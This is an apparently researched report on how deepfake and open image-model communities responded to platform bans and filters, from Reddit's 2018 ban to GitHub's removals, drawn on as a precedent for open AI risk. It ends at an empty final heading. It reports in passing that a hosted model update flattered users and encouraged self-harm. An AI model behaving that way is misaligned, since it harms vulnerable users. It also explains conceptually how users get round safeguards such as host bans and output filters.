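# How deepfake and open image-generation communities responded to bans, filters and scandals, and what that predicts for more dangerous AI

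## Face-swap tools, open image models and the harm they cause

A deepfake is a synthetic image or video that shows an identifiable real person doing something they did not do. Hobbyist programmers wrote the first popular deepfake tools, which swapped one face for another in existing footage. From 2022, companies released general image generators that could draw a realistic scene from a line of text, and some companies let anyone download the whole system. People use both kinds of tool for jokes, art and film effects, but also to make sexual images of women, men and children who never agreed to appear in them. Since 2017, websites, payment companies and legislatures have tried to stop people from making and sharing these sexual images.

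Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images of a real person, including synthetic images, made or shared without that person's consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means real or synthetic sexual images of children, which are illegal to possess in most countries. Journalists often call synthetic NCII "deepfake pornography". *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) notes that campaigners object to the phrase because "pornography" falsely implies that the person shown consented.

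### From face swaps to text prompts

The classic face-swap program pairs one encoder with two decoders. An encoder is a neural network that compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers, and a decoder is a network that rebuilds a picture from such a list. During training, the encoder processes pictures of two people, A and B, but each person has a separate decoder. Because the encoder is shared, its numbers come to describe what the two faces have in common, such as the tilt of the head, the expression and the lighting. B's decoder learns what is particular to B's face. After training, the program runs a video frame of A through the encoder and passes the numbers to B's decoder, which draws B's face with A's expression.

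Ding and colleagues write that the open-source tools of the 2010s relied mainly on generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images, a second learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. This is compatible with the shared-encoder account, because a developer can add the second network to a shared-encoder program to sharpen the faces it draws. Either way, the early tools required technical skill, and the results were uneven.

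A diffusion model can make an image without source footage. To train one, engineers take a very large set of captioned pictures, add varying amounts of random noise to them, and train a network to estimate the noise so that it can be removed. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove a little at a time over many rounds. The user's text steers each round toward a picture that fits the words. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) credits diffusion with the jump in quality between the first DALL-E, which OpenAI released in 2021, and DALL-E 2 a year later.

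*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) treats 2022 as the turning point for image generation, because realistic pictures of people no longer took much skill, time or specialised data. At first, people who misused the new generators mostly targeted celebrities. Within months, community-made software let users train a generator to reproduce a particular face from a few ordinary photographs, so anyone with pictures online could become a target.

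### What changes when a model is public

DALL-E 2 was a hosted service that ran on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could change it or shut it down for everyone. The company screened the training images, users' prompts and the generated images, and could suspend accounts. Some researchers still got sexual content out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of particular people. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022 as an open-weight model. Anyone could download its weights, the numbers that store what a model learned in training, and run it without Stability AI's involvement.

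Developers have fewer options when something goes wrong with an open-weight model than with a hosted one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to the hosted model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version for every user. It cannot do the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI cannot see what people do with their copies, make them install an update or take the copies back.

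A hosted model can still cause harm, but outsiders can press its operator to restrict it. In late December 2025, users of the social network X got Grok, the hosted chatbot of the company xAI, to produce sexualised images of women and children. Kamachee and colleagues put the peak rate at up to 7,751 images an hour. In January, X limited the chatbot's image feature to paying subscribers, though free users could still reach the same model through xAI's website and app. NBC News later reported that Apple had threatened to drop Grok from its app store.

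People who download an open model can also change it. A base model is a large general model, usually made by a company, on which others build smaller variants. Fine-tuning means training a base model further on a small set of examples to add a subject, a style or an ability. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a user who wants better pictures of livestock and trains the model on photographs of cows.

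Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a kind of fine-tuning that takes less computing power than full fine-tuning. Each layer of a network keeps its weights in a grid of numbers, *W*. Full fine-tuning changes *W* itself, while LoRA freezes *W* and trains two thin grids, *B* and *A*, whose product has the same shape as *W*. The adapted layer then computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers, whereas *B* and *A*, with an inner width of 8, hold 16,000 in total. The result is a small add-on file for a base model, which a hobbyist can train on a home computer and share easily. Most of the deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues found were LoRA files. Removing them from a website therefore means dealing with thousands of small uploads by many different people, rather than one large model from one company.

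After a host deletes a banned tool, it can survive as a mirror or a fork. A mirror is an unchanged copy of a file on another host, so it preserves the last version. A fork is a copy of a project's code that other people develop separately, under their own rules, so it can keep improving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review with contributions from over 100 experts, treats removal by a host as a significant barrier for many casual users but a weak one for motivated people, who can look for copies elsewhere.

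A chokepoint is a company or service that many users depend on and that can refuse to serve them, such as a host or a payment processor. Pressure on a chokepoint may end an activity or may move it elsewhere, which is called displacement. A drop in traffic at the old site is weak evidence of which happened, so researchers also need to measure activity in the places users may have moved to.

Developers have two main ways to keep an image model from producing sexual content. One is an output filter, a separate component that checks finished images and blocks those it classes as sexual. This works on a hosted service because the operator runs the filter, but anyone who downloads the model can turn it off. The other is to remove sexual content from the training data, so that the model never learns to produce it well. This limit remains in a downloaded model, and a user who wants the missing ability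 has to train it back in.

Researchers don't yet know how much trouble that causes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing harmful examples from the training data can be ten times more effective against harmful fine-tuning than defences added afterwards, though the model may lose some useful abilities. Casper and colleagues find the evidence mixed. Filtering out whole technical fields seems to give lasting protection, while filtering out simpler tendencies such as toxic language does not, and enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard.

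### Who is harmed

In the newest prevalence survey, led by RMIT University in Melbourne, 7% of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States said they had experienced AI-generated image-based abuse since turning 18, according to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026). The broad definition covered making intimate images of someone with AI, sharing them, and threatening to release them. In a separate survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2.2% said yes to the narrower question of whether anyone had generated such images of them. Both figures depend on people knowing about the images and being willing to mention them.

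Nearly all the targets that outside researchers can count are women. Hawkins and colleagues labelled about 2,000 downloadable deepfake models by the apparent gender of the person each one imitated, and 96% imitated women. The skew is similar among politicians. *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026) linked 138 women and nine men to sexual deepfakes, out of 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) linked 46 women and four men in the European Parliament to them. Only eight of those 50 members, all women, had manipulated sexual images of them online at the time. Others were counted because their portrait appeared beside a link to an undressing app, or because search results remained after the page was gone.

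In the RMIT survey, by contrast, more men than women reported abuse (10.2% against 3.8%). This may be because a catalogue of downloadable models records whom strangers choose to imitate in public, while a survey also picks up private threats. Extortion schemes aimed at men could account for part of the gap. The women in the survey reported worse effects, including fear for their safety and damage to their mental and physical health. Almost 87% of all victims described some effect on their health, relationships, work or money.

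Other people also change their behaviour. Ding and colleagues describe a chilling effect in which women withdraw from online spaces for fear of harassment, and report that schools in Australia and South Korea now let pupils keep their photographs out of the yearbook.

*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) argues that synthetic CSAM often has victims, in answer to the claim that it does less harm than other CSAM because no child was present when it was made. Offenders make images of children who had not previously been abused, make new ones of known survivors, and use them for grooming, coercion and sexual extortion. *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help seeking*, from the child-protection organisation ICMEC Australia, draws on a survey of 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18. AI featured in more than one in four of the cases of image-based child sexual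 abuse that it recorded. The offender may be a classmate. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) cites reports from nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023 of pupils using undressing apps on other pupils, with at least 600 identified victims.

### Who "the community" is

The terms "the deepfake community" and "the open-source community" each cover people who do quite different things and respond to different kinds of pressure.

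Tool developers write the software or train the base models. They range from a lone programmer with a face-swap project to companies such as Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, whose Flux model came out in 2024. Other people fine-tune the released models on a style, a character or a real person and upload the results. Hosts store the code and models and make them easy to find. GitHub hosts code, while Hugging Face and Civitai host models. Most of the almost 35,000 deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues identified were on Civitai. Hosts rarely make anything abusive themselves, but they can delete what others upload.

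Sellers charge for custom images or for undressing apps, which are hosted services that turn an uploaded photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Their customers need no technical knowledge. People who make abusive images may buy from these sellers or run open models on their own machines. Other people make no images but help keep the practice going. Medeiros and colleagues examine posts on the forums 4chan and Reddit, and distinguish people who share images from those who teach newcomers, request pictures, advertise products or just chat, though one post can do several of these. Ding and colleagues also include outside businesses, from search engines to payment processors, most of which exist for other purposes.

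Many users do none of this. Hawkins and colleagues list advertising, animation, architecture and education among the ordinary uses of image models. At the time of their study, the two most popular versions of Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face were together downloaded 5 million times a month. That figure isn't evidence of support for abuse or opposition to it, because it doesn't show what people made with the models. An illustrator who complains about a clumsy nudity filter and a man who wants to make fake nude images of a colleague may post in the same thread and want the same file. But they have different reasons, and different measures would be likely to change their behaviour.

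### Why the record counts as a precedent

A common worry about open AI development is that scattered programmers and users would keep building dangerous capabilities even if asked to stop. Direct evidence is scarce because decentralized software communities seldom face a serious request to stop anything. The communities around face-swap tools and open image models have faced many, from website owners, payment companies, campaigners and lawmakers, and their responses left traces that researchers could count. Casper and colleagues cite the use of modified image models to make synthetic CSAM as part of a growing precedent for people adapting open models to harmful ends. They warn that open models could soon reach capabilities that closed developers regard as critical risks, since by the estimates they cite, open models trail the best closed ones by six to twelve months. Kamachee and colleagues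 argue that obstacles which fail to stop a determined person still reduce the total harm. They therefore reject the pessimistic reading of the precedent, which they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that once one capable, unguarded model is in circulation, restraint by everybody else achieves nothing.

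## Reddit bans r/deepfakes, 2018

The first deepfake community formed on Reddit, a website of user-run forums called subreddits. Late in 2017 an anonymous user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos in which a famous actress's face replaced the performer's. According to Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018), the first videos appeared in r/CelebFakes, where people already shared doctored photographs of celebrities, and fans then set up a separate forum, r/deepfakes. Timothy Anderson of Stanford University dates the new forum to 2 November 2017. *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) uses an archive that begins only on 14 December, three days after Vice's first article about the videos.

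### FakeApp and the growth of the forum

In January 2018 a second anonymous user, unconnected with the first, released a desktop program called FakeApp. DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* (2018) dates the release to early in the month, while Vice dates it to the middle. Until then, people had needed some programming skill to run the face-swap method. According to BBC News' *Deepfake pornographic videos banned by Twitter*, FakeApp users supplied the source material and clicked one button.

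The Next Web (2018) reported on 25 January that the forum had 15,000 members. Two weeks later it had about 90,000. The new program and the heavy press coverage arrived together, so nobody can say how much of the growth each caused. One member later insisted that the media had caused it.

Most of the videos were explicit and showed celebrities, but people also made spoofs of Donald Trump and put Nicolas Cage into films he had never appeared in. One man specialised in placing his wife's face in Hollywood scenes. Engadget's *AI-powered face swapping has taken a dystopian turn* (2018) cited Vice's finding that people were already making sexual videos of women they knew, using photographs from social media accounts.

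Members argued about limits. BBC News reported that some objected when others started using the faces of YouTube personalities, and that one told a poster to take down a clip of a young girl. Warnings also circulated against buying or selling custom videos, because a sale might lead to prosecution. Sophos News' *Deepfakes AI celebrity porn channel shut down by Discord* reported that a deepfake group on the chat service Discord had written rules that allowed only videos of celebrities and public figures and excluded children. The rules included a request for members to be polite to each other, but no request to get consent from the women in the videos.

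### The bans

Gfycat, which hosted short looping clips, was the forum's favourite place to store videos. At the end of January, users noticed that most clips older than a day had gone. Gfycat confirmed to The Next Web that it was deliberately deleting them (*Someone is finally purging the AI-made fake celebrity porn from Reddit*, 2018). Some of the harmless Nicolas Cage clips seem to have disappeared too. Users began uploading the missing videos elsewhere, so displacement started before Reddit acted.

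Discord closed the deepfake group, which had about 150 people online that day, after Business Insider asked about it. Pornhub, where some deepfakes had drawn tens of thousands of views, said it would remove those brought to its attention. Sophos News reported that this meant somebody had to find a video and file a request. Twitter allowed pornography but banned intimate images posted without the subject's consent, and it suspended a deepfake account within hours of an enquiry from Vice.

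Journalists' questions prompted at least two of these bans, but Reddit had left Vice's questions unanswered for 12 days. Some members thought their forum was safe because other companies hosted the videos.

On 7 February 2018 Reddit closed r/deepfakes and split an existing rule in two, one covering "involuntary pornography" and the other covering sexual content involving minors. It also closed r/CelebFakes and a similar forum about YouTube stars, where people had shared Photoshopped nudes for years without interference. DW quoted a Reddit user who supported the enforcement but thought publicity, rather than morals, had prompted it, which fits the timing.

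### Where the members went

Members had started looking for other sites before the ban, and on the day of the ban Vice found them on new Discord channels and their own websites. Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet culture, recorded that members moved to a board on the forum site 8chan and a community on Voat, a Reddit look-alike. Groups banned from other platforms often moved to Voat, according to *I Can't Keep It Up* (2022), which describes an archive of the site up to its last month, December 2020.

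Other members could stay on Reddit, which left up r/FakeApp, r/SFWdeepfakes ("safe for work") and r/videofakes, three offshoots for non-sexual videos. But Reddit banned r/FakeApp nine days later. In March 2022 it rewrote its rule to cover "non-consensual intimate media", and later that year it banned another offshoot. The number of forums it removed for such material rose by 473% after the rule change, according to Gizmodo (2023).

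Programmers were already working on the deepfake code on GitHub, trying to fix eye movements and skin tones. Reddit's ban on the forum did not affect that work, and one of the projects later set its own rules against sexual use.

The most important successor was MrDeepFakes, a website that combined a video library with a discussion forum. Its oldest surviving post dates from 15 February 2018, eight days after the ban. In August 2018, one member wrote that the community had lost many members because of the bans, that another deepfake site had just closed, and that the scene might not survive another setback. The scene survived, and MrDeepFakes stayed open until 2025.

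### What Timmerman and colleagues measured

Timmerman and colleagues compared the old forum, r/deepfakes, with the new one, MrDeepFakes. They used an archive of about 1,250 r/deepfakes threads, which lacked the text of the last month's comments but recorded how many comments each thread had. They also copied every public forum post on MrDeepFakes up to August 2021, about 26,000 posts from almost 4,000 accounts. They sorted the threads by topic, then read 148 discussion threads closely to see what members thought.

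From January 2020 to August 2021, the MrDeepFakes forum averaged about 725 posts a month, roughly 9.5% of r/deepfakes' monthly peak in January 2018. The monthly count was stable and never went above 953.

Paid requests became more common, while discussion declined. In its two months, r/deepfakes had 14 direct requests for a paid video, or about seven a month, whereas MrDeepFakes had 70 threads in its paid-request section in August 2021. The Reddit figure may be too low, since an unknown number of posts disappeared before anyone archived them. Even so, MrDeepFakes had a permanent section for paid work. Of all its request threads, paid and free, 98.5% were for sexual material.

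Technical help was the largest topic on both r/deepfakes (49% of threads) and MrDeepFakes (42%). Beginners had few other places to ask. Stack Overflow, the main question-and-answer site for programmers, had 15 questions about the popular face-swap program DeepFaceLab, and only six had answers. More than half of a sample of 30 YouTube tutorials linked to the GitHub page of DeepFaceLab or its sister program. Both pages directed readers to MrDeepFakes, a pornography site, so someone who wanted to learn film effects could easily end up there.

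Members also expected to lose any other meeting place. One wrote that a Discord group would probably get banned even though it was non-sexual. More than 250 people viewed the researchers' notice offering paid interviews, and one gave an interview.

Posters disagreed about the forum's main product, sexual deepfakes made without consent. Some said they were wrong. Others replied that a video is not violence, or that people had pasted celebrities' heads onto naked bodies for decades. Everyone who commented on fraud or deception opposed it, partly because they expected it to bring new legal restrictions.

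### MrDeepFakes at its height

Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, collected public posts, profiles and video descriptions from the site in October and November 2023. They did not download the videos or contact any members. By then MrDeepFakes had 611,000 forum accounts and about 43,000 sexual deepfakes of some 3,800 people, with more than 1.5 billion views. Only 657 accounts had uploaded over 95% of the videos.

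The site attracted little interest in its first few years, but uploads and paid requests took off from 2021, when Google searches for deepfakes were also rising. Forum conversation hardly grew. Han and colleagues counted about 43,000 posts, some 17,000 more than Timmerman and colleagues had found 27 months earlier, or around 640 more a month. Deleted posts and different collection methods make this a rough comparison, but it suggests that the newcomers mostly came to watch or buy.

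A buyer posted a request, and sellers usually replied by asking for a private message. Nearly 95% of the 830 paid requests got a public answer, half of them within 16 hours. Only 58 posts mentioned a price that a buyer or seller would accept. These prices averaged $87.50 and ranged from $1 to $1,500, though most bargaining happened in private. Moderators told buyers to distrust any price under $50. The site checked that sellers could make deepfakes, gave them a badge, and let them charge for downloads in its own tokens, which customers bought with Bitcoin.

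Han and colleagues analysed 263 of the paid requests to find out what buyers wanted. Almost a quarter expressed sexual interest in the target, and a few buyers said they wanted to humble or punish a woman. Buyers presented 7% of the requests as a service to other members, such as filling a gap in the collection. Some called the sellers artists and the videos masterpieces. Han and colleagues regard this wish to contribute to a community as different from the motives described in most earlier research on online abuse, which were to hurt, control or profit from a target.

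The site had rules much like those of the old Discord group. It allowed videos only of celebrities, defined by follower counts such as 100,000 on Instagram, and it banned scenes of rape, abuse or humiliation. Han and colleagues looked up the 1,942 people who appeared most often and found that 271 (14%) fell far short of the threshold. Two uploaders had made over 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newscasters, most of them barely known online. Searches for violent terms turned up 1,017 videos. In eight of the requests, buyers said openly that the target was not a celebrity. One of these buyers described the target as a partner and later thanked a seller for the finished video, and moderators had left the request up.

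Members were fairly reliable teachers. The main guide to the program DeepFaceLab had 2 million views, and several of the program's authors were active on the forum. About 81% of question threads received a reply, with a median wait of 3.4 hours. On Stack Overflow, which had some 26 million members, 80% of questions received a reply, with a median wait of 40 minutes. People who had joined the forum within the previous 45 days started 39% of its question threads. Members also gave away sets of face pictures that took hours to assemble. Only two of the 711 threads offering them asked for money.

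This help softened the effect of later restrictions. In May 2022 Google banned deepfake training on Colab, a service that lends people powerful processors, sometimes for free. Many members had relied on it because they could not afford the hardware. They complained, traded workarounds, and then moved some of that advice into private messages to hide it from Google. Two years later, some members reported that Colab still worked for them, while others got errors. Han and colleagues conclude from such exchanges that a platform's ban does not end the abuse but makes it more expensive, perhaps enough to deter people with little money or skill.

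### What the ban achieved

The ban removed sexual deepfakes from one of the world's most popular websites, where people could come across them by accident. In the Timmerman archive, 95% of the people who posted on r/deepfakes did so ten times or fewer, and people who posted so rarely seem unlikely to have followed the forum to a specialised site. The largest known successor stayed small for about three years. Women benefited whenever a deepfake that would have featured them was not made or watched during that time.

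It is unclear how much of the gain was due to Reddit's ban. Press coverage peaked in January 2018, so activity would probably have fallen anyway. Five companies acted within about two weeks, so it is hard to isolate the effect of Reddit's ban. There is also no similar forum that was left alone to compare with r/deepfakes.

Timmerman and colleagues put more weight on the costs. They argue that Reddit removed the technical help along with the pornography, and that both then regrew together on MrDeepFakes, a site that existed for the pornography. They warn that blanket bans can strengthen the very uses they are meant to suppress. The way tutorials led people to MrDeepFakes supports this argument, as does the members' distrust of other platforms, which r/FakeApp's removal can only have deepened. But Reddit's ban was not quite a blanket one, because r/SFWdeepfakes remained open to anyone who wanted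 help without pornography. Timmerman and colleagues think distrust of outside platforms still kept people on MrDeepFakes, though they call for more research into why it remained the preferred place for technical help.

The market is also hard to blame on the ban alone. People were already advertising custom videos while r/deepfakes was open. An independent site could give that trade its own section, badges and currency, which Reddit would have been very unlikely to do. But the big increase came three years after the ban, when interest in deepfakes was rising generally, and some of it would surely have happened wherever the community was hosted.

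A firmer verdict would need a count of the people who stopped. Ding and colleagues write that many members moved to MrDeepFakes, but no study has measured how many. The 90,000 subscribers included people who had joined out of curiosity, and only about 1,500 accounts appear in the archive of posts. Some of the nearly 4,000 accounts that later posted on MrDeepFakes must have belonged to the same people, but Timmerman and colleagues did not match names between the two sites, and members advised each other to use throwaway accounts. Others went to Voat, 8chan or private chats, which neither study covers. These figures would also miss anyone who lost interest in February 2018 or carried on alone.

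## DeepNude, DeepFaceLab and GitHub's removals, 2019 to 2026

After Reddit closed r/deepfakes, programmers kept improving face-swap code on GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing software. In the summer of 2019, people began uploading copies of DeepNude there, a program whose only purpose was to undress women in photographs, after its maker had withdrawn it.

### DeepNude's withdrawal

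DeepNude turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude with one click. It came already trained, whereas FakeApp's users had to gather pictures and train the program on each new face. DeepNude had learned only from pictures of women and, as Ding and colleagues note, could not produce images of men. Mic's *An app that makes deepfake nudes was shut down by its creator* dates the public release to 23 June 2019. The free version put a large watermark across each picture, while the $50 version only stamped the word "fake" on it.

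Motherboard, Vice's technology site, exposed DeepNude on 26 June 2019. Its anonymous programmer, who went by Alberto, withdrew it the next day. Cole (2019), in *Creator of DeepNude, App That Undresses Photos of Women, Takes It Offline*, attributed the decision to overloaded servers and the harm the app might do. According to Thalen, in *GitHub bans copies of 'DeepNude' app that undresses women in photos*, the programmer said publicly that the chance of misuse was "too high" and predicted that some copies would circulate anyway.

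They did so almost at once. A Reddit user posted a link to a cracked copy the same day, according to the timeline *DeepNude Chronologie*. The Register's *DeepNude's makers tried to deep-six their pervy AI app* (2019) described hundreds of people trading the paid version on file-sharing networks, with some copies infected with malware. It also described a Discord server with more than 20,000 members that promoted the app. Strangers had fixed bugs and removed the watermark. The makers had warned that getting DeepNude from other sources would break their website's terms, but the warning doesn't seem to have had any effect.

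DeepNude used a server only once, after installation, to download its trained model of about 2.1 gigabytes from rented cloud storage. That storage later went offline, but people who had already installed DeepNude kept a working copy and passed the model on along with the program. If DeepNude had needed the storage for every picture, as a hosted service does, it would have stopped working for everyone. A developer who wants to be able to recall a tool has to make it depend on a server in this way before releasing it.

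The press may have helped the copies spread. The Columbia Journalism Review's *After DeepNude, ideas for more conscientious coverage of synthetic media* (2019) reports that visitors overwhelmed DeepNude's website after Motherboard's article, and that some readers accused Motherboard of making an obscure app famous. Motherboard had also published partly censored fake nudes of celebrities, which it took down with an apology. But its reporter had expected the coverage to make platforms act, and they did. No one can tell how many people would have found DeepNude without the article.

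The withdrawal ended official sales after four days, which must have put off some buyers. But the programmer's change of mind may have been incomplete. Harin (2019), in *GitHub Bans Copies Of DeepNude, The App Used To Undresses Women*, reports that one of the repositories GitHub removed that July belonged to DeepNude's creator.

### Why copies outlast a removal

GitHub keeps each project in a repository, which holds the files and a record of past changes. When GitHub disables a repository, nobody can download it anymore, but people who already did still have the files and usually the record of changes, so any of them can continue the work or upload it elsewhere. Kendra Albert of Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic told CJR that journalists should worry more about linking to GitHub than to deepfake websites, because anyone can copy code from GitHub freely, while a commercial site may put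 its app behind a paywall.

Each fork is a separate repository with its own owner, who may have changed the code. According to *Nuances and Challenges of Moderating a Code Collaboration Platform* (Tucker, Coogan and Pace, 2024), GitHub confirms in copyright cases that a fork contains the disputed material before disabling it. GitHub records which repositories are forks of which, but it has no such record for a copy that someone uploads as a new repository, and a search for the original name will miss that copy if it has been renamed.

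GitHub could search for matching code instead, but Tucker and colleagues expect such a filter to produce huge numbers of false alarms because programmers widely reuse the same solutions. For example, DeepNude's maker built it on pix2pix, a general program from Berkeley researchers that converts one kind of image into another, so a search for DeepNude's code could also turn up ordinary research. The Register points out that a Brazilian university group had made a similar model a year earlier to put clothes on pictures of naked women.

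GitHub uses human reviewers for most violations other than spam. It told Motherboard in 2019 that it investigated reports of abuse but did not proactively monitor what users posted, so someone had to find and report each copy of a banned program. Reviewers also have to be careful because removing one widely used piece of code can break many programs that rely on it.

### From obscenity to purpose

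In early July 2019, GitHub removed several repositories containing reconstructed versions of DeepNude under a guideline against pornographic posts and "obscene sexual content". The guideline fit poorly because a repository can hold all the code for making fake nudes without containing any pictures. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, argue that it failed to distinguish sexual content from a tool's potential to generate it. By 2023, GitHub had broader wording against content "associated with sexual exploitation or abuse", but several DeepNude copies still appeared to be on the site that autumn.

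GitHub had been gentler with faceswap, the older face-swap project that set its own rules against sexual use. It seems to have limited downloads to logged-in users in 2018 and apparently lifted that limit in 2019. Some contributors worked on faceswap through anonymous second accounts. Gorwa and Veale find this significant because programmers on GitHub normally want credit for work on a popular project. These contributors evidently expected people to misuse the code but kept improving it.

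GitHub had learned from two earlier disputes that removing a tool could anger developers. In 2020 it took down youtube-dl, a program for downloading online videos, after a complaint from the American recording industry. Developers protested that people used it for archiving, teaching and journalism. GitHub restored it and set up a $1 million fund to defend developers against similar complaints. The next year GitHub removed sample code that exploited flaws in Microsoft's email software. Security researchers routinely publish such code once a fix is available, and they were angry, partly because Microsoft owned GitHub. GitHub then adopted a rule that allowed attack code for research but banned using the site to deliver malware in active attacks.

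This kind of code is dual-use, so the same program can serve good and bad ends. Gorwa and Veale describe three ways for a host to judge it: by what the developer intended, what people have done with it, or what they could do with it. Intentions are the easiest to check, because developers describe their projects in public. A host needs evidence from outside its own site to judge actual misuse. Judging possible misuse means predicting what strangers will think of, and users often find uses that the developer never imagined.

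Hugging Face struggled with such a judgement in 2022. A YouTuber had fine-tuned a language model on posts from an extremist 4chan board and let it post more than 30,000 messages there. Hugging Face's chief executive disliked the experiment but at first offered to keep the model up, with more warnings and without the features that let visitors run it with one click. The company then blocked the model altogether, and one user objected that "a model is a tool".

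In April 2024 GitHub proposed a rule based on a project's intended use. *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* would have banned projects "designed for" making non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) or disinformation, and projects that encouraged or suggested such uses. GitHub cited the coming elections, several prominent cases of sexual deepfakes and the bills they had prompted. It compared the proposal to its malware rule and gave the public 30 days to comment.

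Most of the surviving comments in GitHub's *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools* are critical. One person asked whether GitHub would now remove Stable Diffusion. Others thought GitHub should leave the matter to governments, or target finished images instead of tools. One asked why GitHub had never acted against video game cheating software, and another asked whether it would ban kitchen knives too. A GitHub employee replied that the rule would spare Stable Diffusion and other general-purpose tools. Code for removing a model's restrictions could also stay if people shared it for research.

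GitHub's current policy covers NCII, child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and violent extremist propaganda, but no longer lists disinformation. Reviewers look at a project's configuration, marketing and documentation, the websites it links to and the kind of help its developers give.

Drawing the line at purpose makes sense because an unskilled person can use a ready-made undressing program, while a general model takes more work to misuse. GitHub expected the rule to make tools "configured for harm" much less available to a mass audience. There are also few other ways to restrain a program like DeepNude. Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, point out that developers of large image generators can block certain words in a prompt, but the user of an undressing program supplies only a photograph. If GitHub banned everything that could make a deepfake, it would take useful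 software away from many people who had done nothing wrong.

The commenter who had asked about Stable Diffusion made the best case against GitHub's line. Stable Diffusion was already a common way to make deepfakes, so a rule that exempted it would not prevent many of them. Another commenter pointed out that developers could market a tool as something else. GitHub's list of factors partly covers that problem, since reviewers can also consider a tool's configuration and links, but it doesn't resolve the objection about Stable Diffusion. However, a stricter rule at GitHub would not have prevented many deepfakes either, because most of the add-on files that turn a general model into a deepfake model were on Civitai, and copies of the base models were available in many places. The objection shows how little one code host can do about general models, but it doesn't show that GitHub should have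 removed them.

American states differ on when someone is liable for providing a tool. Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 state laws on synthetic intimate images and found that only five explicitly targeted technology companies or tools. Tennessee made it an offence to produce or distribute tools "designed for" making the prohibited material. Arkansas let its attorney general sue the provider of a tool that someone had used to make it, if the tool lacked reasonable safeguards. An undressing app could therefore break Tennessee's law, but not Arkansas's, before anyone used it. A general image model might be legal in Tennessee and still expose its provider to a lawsuit in Arkansas.

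### DeepFaceLab

DeepFaceLab was harder to classify than DeepNude or Stable Diffusion. It swaps faces in any kind of video, and its developers released the code in 2018. *DeepFaceLab* (Petrov, Gao and colleagues, 2020) presents it as a tool for entertainment and for research on detecting fakes. Detectors need realistic examples to learn from, and the developers report that material made with their methods was used in a detection contest run by Facebook and Microsoft. Motherboard connected the program to the satirical series *Sassy Justice*, a Kendrick Lamar video and an advertisement for the Belgian Football Association. But Timmerman and colleagues found that DeepFaceLab's GitHub page also directed people who wanted help to MrDeepFakes.

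In the comment thread on the 2024 proposal, DeepFaceLab's developer wrote that GitHub would remove the repository in three days. A GitHub employee replied that the company did not want to lose this kind of research, offered more time and asked for "a few modifications". Support staff then told the developer to take out the links to MrDeepFakes. The developer objected that the links led only to the forum, and that GitHub might still remove the repository a year later under new policies.

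So GitHub had asked for a change to the links, and the code could apparently have stayed as it was. The change would have mattered because, without the links, a beginner could have used DeepFaceLab and never come across MrDeepFakes.

The developer also warned that removals would drive researchers underground, and threatened to give a new face-replacement tool only to "VIP customers". If the developer did this, the rule kept at least one improvement out of free circulation, which is a success if the goal is for fewer people to have the newest tools. But the customers willing to pay for a private version may be the ones more likely to do harm with it.

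The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American campaign group, had put GitHub on its annual "Dirty Dozen List" two years running. In a letter to GitHub that spring, NCOSE (2024) complained of a 20% rise in "nudification" repositories. By October, GitHub had removed DeepFaceLab and several other repositories under the new rule, according to NCOSE's *An Ecosystem of Exploitation* (2024).

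The details of DeepFaceLab's removal are unclear. GitHub's thread confirms the warning but does not record the removal, or whether the developer ever took out the links. In April 2025, Ding and Suresh still described DeepFaceLab as the most popular program of its kind on GitHub, with 17,200 stars (user bookmarks). They may have taken the number from an earlier visit, or the repository may have come back for a time.

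NCOSE's *VICTORY! Microsoft's GitHub Takes Concrete Steps to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse* credits the group's campaign with the rule change. GitHub published its proposal within about two weeks of the 2024 list, so the campaign may well have played a part, but GitHub gave other reasons and never acknowledged the campaign. NCOSE also calls the change quiet, although GitHub had announced it on its blog and asked for comments.

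In the same article, NCOSE says, without giving a source, that people used DeepFaceLab's code to make 95% of all deepfakes. Petrov and colleagues called DeepFaceLab the "current dominant" face-swapping framework in 2020, but they were describing their own work, and dominance among face-swapping programs is a much narrower claim. Measuring a share of all deepfakes would require a representative sample and knowledge of which software made each one. By 2024 people were also using undressing apps and thousands of modified image models, so 95% is hard to believe for that year. DeepFaceLab was clearly popular, and its removal mattered, but the 95% figure is not a reliable measure of how much abuse the removal prevented.

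### Enforcement since the removal

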